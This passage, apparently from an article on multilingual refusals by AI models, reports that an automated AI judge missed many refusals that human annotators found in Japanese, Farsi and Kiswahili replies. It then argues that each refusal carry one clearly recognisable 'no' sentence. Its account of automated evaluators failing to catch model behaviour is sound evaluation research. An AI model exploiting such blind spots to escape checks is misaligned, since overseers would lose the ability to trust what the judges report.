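Developers can't rely on an AI judge to catch these problems. In one set of 400 replies to Japanese prompts, human annotators found 152 refusals by one model, but the AI judge detected only 67. It detected 150 of the other model's 224 refusals. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of a reply. The judge may just have been weak in these languages, since it also missed a Kiswahili reply that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). The human annotators found the refusals, but they were looking for them, and a user hoping for a certificate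 might miss them.

Refusals can therefore vary a good deal in form, as long as each contains one sentence that native readers recognise as a "no". The assistant can put an apology, a reason or sympathy before or after that sentence and use whatever honorifics the language requires, but it shouldn't replace the sentence with a hint, even if some users would find a hint gentler.
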